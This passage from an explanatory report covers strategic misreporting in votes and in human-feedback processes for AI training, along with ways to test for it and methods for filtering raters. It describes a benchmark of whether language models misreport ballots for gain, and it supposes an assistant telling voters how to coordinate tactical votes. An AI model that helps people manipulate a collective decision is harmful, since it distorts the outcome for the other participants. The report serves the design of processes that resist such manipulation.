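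The result applies only as the number of options grows. A computer can easily try all 120 complete rankings of five options, or all of the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten, so the theorem doesn't protect a panel choosing among ten drafts. With 20 options, there are more than two quintillion rankings, and trying them all is no longer practical.

Adding a stage can make it harder to work out how to misreport. In *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections*, Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) studied votes in which any options tied for first place face each other again under the same rule. Under the veto rule, where each person votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins, finding a group's best misreport is easy in a single vote but NP-complete with a runoff. The same is true, even for a single misreporter, when each person gives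 one point to every option in the top half of their ranking. They found no well-known rule that a runoff made easier to manipulate, though they constructed artificial rules for which it did. Their runoffs happen only after a tie, so the results don't directly cover the usual two-round runoff.

The main objection is that the hardest cases may be rare. Fitzsimmons and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts often seem to work very well on election problems. They also cite a theorem that any fast shortcut must fail on a great many large cases unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. But those failures could still be a tiny share of all possible cases, and they may not resemble real votes.

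*Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) supports the objection with ranked polls from the 2024 Republican presidential primary. Its methods shrink an election to a smaller problem without losing accuracy, and they show that several candidates would have done best by boosting someone else instead of themselves. A campaign group with good polling could make similar calculations, even under a rule that is hard to manipulate in theory.

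### What changes when participants can ask an AI

AI advice could make such calculations available to everyone. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test whether language models can find misreports that get them a better result. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, approval, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and the Copeland rule. The model plays one voter and sees the rule, its assigned preferences and everyone else's ballots. Depending on the prompt, it is asked to vote sincerely, asked to get the best result it can, reminded that honest voting matters, or told to act as an expert in voting theory.

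A program called an oracle tries every possible ballot to find exactly which misreports would help. In half the elections, at least one misreport would help. The other half test whether a model misreports even when none would help.

The paper describes a plan to collect 9,600 responses from four model configurations, but it reports no language model responses yet, so its question is still unanswered. It gives only baselines for comparison. A voter who fills in a ballot at random finds a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections where one exists, and departs from the sincere ballot in 93% of the elections where none exists. To show strategic skill, a model would have to beat 22% on the first measure and stay well below 93% on the second. The random voter's success rate also varies by rule.

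| Rule | Random ballots that succeed when a profitable misreport exists |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 30% |
| Plurality | 27% |
| Copeland | 22% |
| Approval | 19% |
| Borda | 13% |

The high figure for instant-runoff voting is surprising, since other studies rank it among the hardest rules to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate votes. When the networks had limited information about the other ballots, instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard to manipulate and the Borda count comparatively easy. The two sets of figures measure different things, but they suggest that the main obstacle to manipulating an instant runoff is a lack of information about the other ballots.

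Even without results from language models, the oracle shows that the difficulty of finding a useful misreport does not protect a small vote. The oracle is a simple search, and an AI that can write and run a short program can do the same search for any participant who knows the other ballots. Software also removes the effort of searching, so the small but common gains that Eggers and Nowacki found may become worth pursuing.

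AI advice could also help people coordinate. In the earlier pushover example, an assistant could tell each of A's 45 supporters to vote for C with a probability of two in nine. On average, ten would do so, and the plan would succeed about nine times in ten, without the supporters contacting one another. The assistant would still need a good estimate of each option's support. A designer can therefore protect the process better by limiting what participants know about the current totals than by choosing a complicated rule.

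### Matching the design to its purpose

The best design depends on what the developer wants to learn or decide. If sincerity matters most, the median rule suits options that lie along a line, and random dictatorship works for any preferences but gives lower-quality results. The table compares the other choices.

| Design | To choose a widely acceptable option | To measure what people want | To judge a question of fact |
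|---|---|---|---|
| One ranked ballot | Usually good, but may drop a compromise too early | Good if participants don't know the likely result | Poor, because voters can't learn from one another |
| Approval, then a two-way vote | Good after removing duplicates | Fair, because approvals depend on expectations | Fair, if voters see the approvals before the second round |
| More than two finalists | Good if later rounds narrow the choice to two | Fair, because compromise votes continue | Fair, with more time to examine the options |
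| Last two-way vote | Good, whatever comes before it | Good, but only for the last two options | Good after a poll |
| Fresh panel for each stage | Fair, with less precise results | Good as an independent check | Fair, if the new panel sees the earlier totals |
| Hidden interim totals | Fair, because voters may not see that a compromise needs help | Good | Poor |
| Published interim totals | Good if voters use them to rescue a compromise | Poor | Good if most people would respond to the fact in the same way |

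## Testing a process for misreporting

A process that looks safe in theory can still reward false reports, so a designer should test it before relying on its results. A search before launch shows whether people could gain by misreporting. A randomised pilot, a comparison with reports that don't affect the outcome, and checks on live data then show whether people actually misreport.

### Searching for profitable reports before launch

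The designer starts with realistic preferences, which can come from a simulation or a small pilot. The designer runs everyone's sincere reports through every stage and records the final result, then replaces one person's report with each possible alternative, reruns the whole process, and checks whether that person would prefer the new result. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues did this for small elections. They chose the elections in their benchmark so that a false report would help the voter in half of them, but a designer who wants to know how often misreporting helps must not select cases by whether it does.

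The designer should record how often a false report benefits the person who makes it, how much that person gains, and how much everyone else loses. In the earlier pushover example, with choices valued at 10, 5 and 0, each of A's 45 supporters gains 5 points when A replaces B, and each of the other 55 people loses 5.

Changing one report at a time can miss lies that work only when several people tell them together. In the earlier compromise example, one supporter of C can't make B win, but two can. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) searches for groups whose members would all gain by misreporting together. It uses about 21,000 sets of rankings, made by varying some 2,400 originals from Netflix film ratings and political elections. Under instant-runoff voting, such a group existed in fewer than 12% of the Netflix cases, whether there were three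 options or 11.

Durand explains the differences between rules with a simple model in which some share of voters have the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. In a large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result if that share is below a threshold, and almost never if it is above. The table gives the thresholds for four rules.

| Rule | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
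|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

Offering fewer options therefore makes most of these rules safer, although people may manipulate the stage that removes the other options. The model predicted the order of most rules well in both datasets, but real preferences are less regular than the model assumes, so a designer shouldn't use the thresholds as pass marks. Durand's software labels a case "undecided" when it can neither find a manipulation nor rule one out. A designer should report these cases separately instead of counting them as safe.

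An exhaustive search is impossible for RLHF. A rater who makes 100 comparisons can answer them in 2^100 ways, and testing each would take a training run. The designer can instead try a short list of plausible lies, such as reversing every answer on one topic or ranking a strong rival to the rater's favorite response below weaker ones. The designer can screen the list with a small reward model and run full training only for the lies that seem to benefit the rater most. Even if none of these lies works, a cleverer lie might, as researchers discovered with the machine-learned auctions that An and Du describe.

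These searches also assume that the misreporter knows everyone else's reports. For a more realistic estimate, the designer can generate many plausible sets of other people's reports and average the misreporter's gain across them. The Journal of Politics Blog reports that opportunities to gain under instant-runoff voting tended to disappear once voters were less sure of the result.

### Running a randomised pilot

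The designer can test whether people would make the false reports that would benefit them by randomly dividing pilot participants into groups. One group gets only the basic instructions, another also learns how the organisers will combine the reports, and a third sees interim results. The ultimatum-game experiments used a similar design, telling only some participants that their choices would train an AI.

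*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for such a pilot. Its 657 participants used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told about half of them that they would get personal recommendations afterwards, which gave them a stake in what the algorithm learned. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

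Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard about listening time. Expecting recommendations added 3.6 ratings. It is hard to explain all the results by saying that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. For example, the listening-time group gave three fewer ratings than people who heard nothing new, although its instructions didn't mention ratings.

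These results show that people adapt their behavior to what they believe about an algorithm, but not that they misreport their preferences. Someone who marks more songs as liked may be expressing more of their real tastes. The information also had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations, which is surprising if they were acting strategically. Some of the effect may have come from habit or from following instructions. The clearest evidence of misreporting came from a survey afterwards, in which some participants said that on real platforms they ignored content they liked to avoid being shown too much of it.

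A pilot for an AI process should therefore measure false reports directly and vary both people's information and their stake in the result. Testing whether a stake changes the effect of information takes about four times as many people as measuring a single effect of the same size.

Even a simple comparison needs a fairly large pilot. If the true misreporting rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

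(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 gives the pilot an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, known as 80% power. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 people per group, and telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200. Collective Constitutional AI, with about 1,000 participants, could have run the first comparison. InstructGPT, with 40 contractors, could have detected only a very large effect.

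The test needs more people if they vote in groups that see their own running totals, because members of a group influence one another. The designer then has to assign whole groups to each version. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' behaviour, each version needs 1.95 times as many people, or about 840 instead of 430.

### Comparing with a report that has no effect

To recognise a false report, the designer needs some other evidence of what the person wants. The designer can, for example, ask for a second, confidential report that can't affect the result, and compare it with the one that counts. Election researchers do much the same when they ask voters for their favourite candidate. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) compares the party that people ranked first in a survey with the one they voted for or planned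 to vote for. Most of those who voted for a party larger than their favourite had a favourite that was too small to win seats.

The two reports can differ even when nobody is misreporting strategically. People change their minds, misread questions or have no settled view. They may also take less care over an answer that has no effect. A complicated rule can also produce false reports without any strategy. Dellis and Kröger (2024) found in a laboratory study of instant-runoff voting that complexity made strategic voting harder, but voters tended to respond by following a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

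The order of the questions matters too. Wu describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices, and the swapped choice then influenced what they chose later. Someone who has just cast a tactical vote may similarly come to prefer the option they voted for. The designer should therefore ask a random half of participants for the confidential report first.

Repeated questions show how much mismatch to expect without any strategy. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can help, and they recommend varying the wording and order as well. Suppose that when people answer the confidential question twice, 20% give different answers, but 24% of confidential reports differ from the reports that count. If every misreporter's two reports differ, the share of misreporters is

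(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 5%

This noise means the pilot needs many more people. With 20% ordinary inconsistency, misreporting rates of 5% and 10% appear as mismatch rates of 24% and 28%. Telling those apart takes about 1,880 people per group, more than four times the earlier figure. Simpler questions that people answer more consistently would reduce that number.

The direction of the mismatches gives further evidence. If both reports are equally noisy and their order is random, about as many people should switch from a weak option to a strong one as in the other direction. Suppose 100 people switch between a weak principle and a strong one, and 70 of them support the weak one in private but vote for the strong one. Chance alone would produce 70 or more switches in that direction about once in 25,000 times. The designer still has to consider other explanations, such as people wanting to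 back the winner.

This method can't detect a misreporter who tells the same lie twice. A campaigner who suspects that the organisers will compare the answers has a strong reason to repeat the lie.

### Looking for traces in live data

After launch, the designer can look for extreme scores, reports that change as an option's chances change, and people who seem to act together. None of these proves misreporting. A rater who gives only 0s and 100s may be exaggerating or may have strong opinions.

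Scores can also be skewed by who responds, even when every rating is honest. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) analyses an example in which half the raters would give a score of 1 and half would give 2, so the true average is 1.5. If everyone who would give 1 responds but only a quarter of those who would give 2 do, the observed average is 1.2.

The designer can test whether reports follow an option's chances by comparing votes before and after one proposal overtakes another. But early and late voters may be different kinds of people, so showing the totals to randomly chosen participants at different times is a better test. Asking people which options they expect to succeed and how sure they are also helps, because Plutowski and colleagues found that confidence in these predictions was strongly related to strategic voting.

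Looking for coordination is easier when the designer knows what each person wants. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, developed a test for people who rank one another's work, such as students grading their classmates. A student can gain by ranking close rivals last. The test works in three steps:

1. Measure how much each person's ranking helps their own work, compared with a random ranking.
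2. Randomly reassign the authors many times, without making anyone the author of work they ranked, and repeat the measurement.
3. Report manipulation if the real rankings help their authors more than nearly all the reassigned ones would.

If the organisers assign work at random and honest people's judgments are unrelated to their own work, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, such as 5%.

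The team tried the test on 55 students who were told to manipulate in a ranking game. In the first four rounds they played against honest computer players, and in the fifth against one another. The table shows how often the test detected manipulation in random sets of 20 students, with and without a set of honest rankings for comparison.

| Round | With honest rankings | Without honest rankings |
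|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

The test detects only manipulation that succeeds. In the first round, about half of the students whose strategies the team could identify reversed the true order, which gained them nothing on average. By the fourth round, nearly all were putting their closest rivals last, and the test always detected this when honest rankings were available. Without them, the test measured each student's success against other manipulators, so tactics designed to beat honest players often looked unsuccessful. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low figures in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of who ranked whom.

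A designer could adapt this test to a public process in which people propose principles and vote on one another's. But someone who proposes a cautious principle will probably dislike permissive ones, so their sincere votes may help their own proposal. A positive result would then show that people's votes favour their own proposals, but not whether they voted sincerely or strategically.

Behaviour alone may not show how much a user's choices reflect preference and how much they reflect inattention. Suppose a user in Cai and Li's model of user feedback chooses model A's answers 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with 60% of people preferring those answers, or everyone may prefer them and the user may pay attention only a fifth of the time. Expert labels for a few dozen comparisons would help by giving a separate estimate of how often model A's answers are better.

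For RLHF, the developer can also examine the reward model. Wu found that comparing several reward models trained on suspect data with several trained on clean data could reveal corruption even when only 10% of comparisons were reversed. Developers rarely have data they know to be clean, but confidential reports from the pilot might be clean enough to use instead.

### Why most flagged people may be honest

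A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 3% of 10,000 people misreport, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest people. It would flag 725 people, of whom 485 are honest.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporters | 300 | 240 |
| Honest people | 9,700 | 485 |
| Total | 10,000 | 725 |

About two in three of the flagged people are honest. For nine in ten flagged people to be misreporters, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of honest people. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only 11% of the people who failed both would be honest. But a sincere person with unusual opinions is likely to fail both.

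The total number of flags can still give a rough estimate of how common misreporting is. In this example, the estimated rate is

(share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

With 7.25% flagged, this gives the correct figure of 3%. But if the test flags 7.25% of honest people instead of 5%, it would produce the same 725 flags even if nobody misreported. The designer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on people who have no reason to lie, ideally in the pilot.

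### Changing the rule or excluding people

If the evidence of misreporting is convincing, the designer can change the rule so that false reports no longer benefit whoever makes them. The designer doesn't need to know who is lying. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses one such change, replacing the average of raters' scores with the median.

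A new rule can create new problems. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) contains a proof that a rule for combining numerical estimates can be safe from manipulation in every case only if it handles each question separately. The answers may then contradict one another. Suppose three people say what percentage of sensitive requests a model should answer directly, answer with a warning, or decline:

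| | Answer directly | Answer with a warning | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The medians add up to only 90%, and any method of sharing out the missing 10% links the questions again. The designer should therefore repeat the search and the pilot after every change to the rule.

Excluding people is quicker and doesn't require changing the rule. Excluding fake accounts is clearly justified, since they don't represent separate people. Exclusion is much harder to justify when the only evidence is an unusual pattern of answers. Suppose 10% of participants hold a minority view, and a test flags 32% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The test flags just 5% of people overall, but excluding them cuts the minority's share from 10% to about 7%.

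Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that common filters remove people for disagreeing. They tested three filters on two sets of answers in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of participants. In one set, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Across both sets, it was best to remove fewer than 5% of people, since removing more pushed the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to give the same answer repeatedly.

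Quality targets can encourage excessive filtering. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that standard measures of agreement reward developers for removing people who disagree, so a dataset can appear better because it represents fewer views.

Some methods try to reduce the influence of unreliable raters without excluding them. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters, so someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group still counts as reliable. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everyone. But if most members of a group agreed to misreport, *NUTMEG* would probably treat their answers as the group's sincere view.

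*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes one underlying preference for each comparison and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. If raters are equally reliable and the formula's scaling setting is 0.5, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.98 and a 3–2 vote has 0.53. Two raters who can't change the result of a comparison could therefore still nearly halve its weight by voting against the other three.

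Before excluding anyone because of their answers, the designer should calculate the result with and without the flagged people. If the result is the same, there is little reason to remove them. If it changes, the decision depends on a group that may be mostly honest, so the designer should look for evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as duplicate accounts or payments for votes. Without such evidence, it is safer to keep their reports, change the rule and collect new reports.
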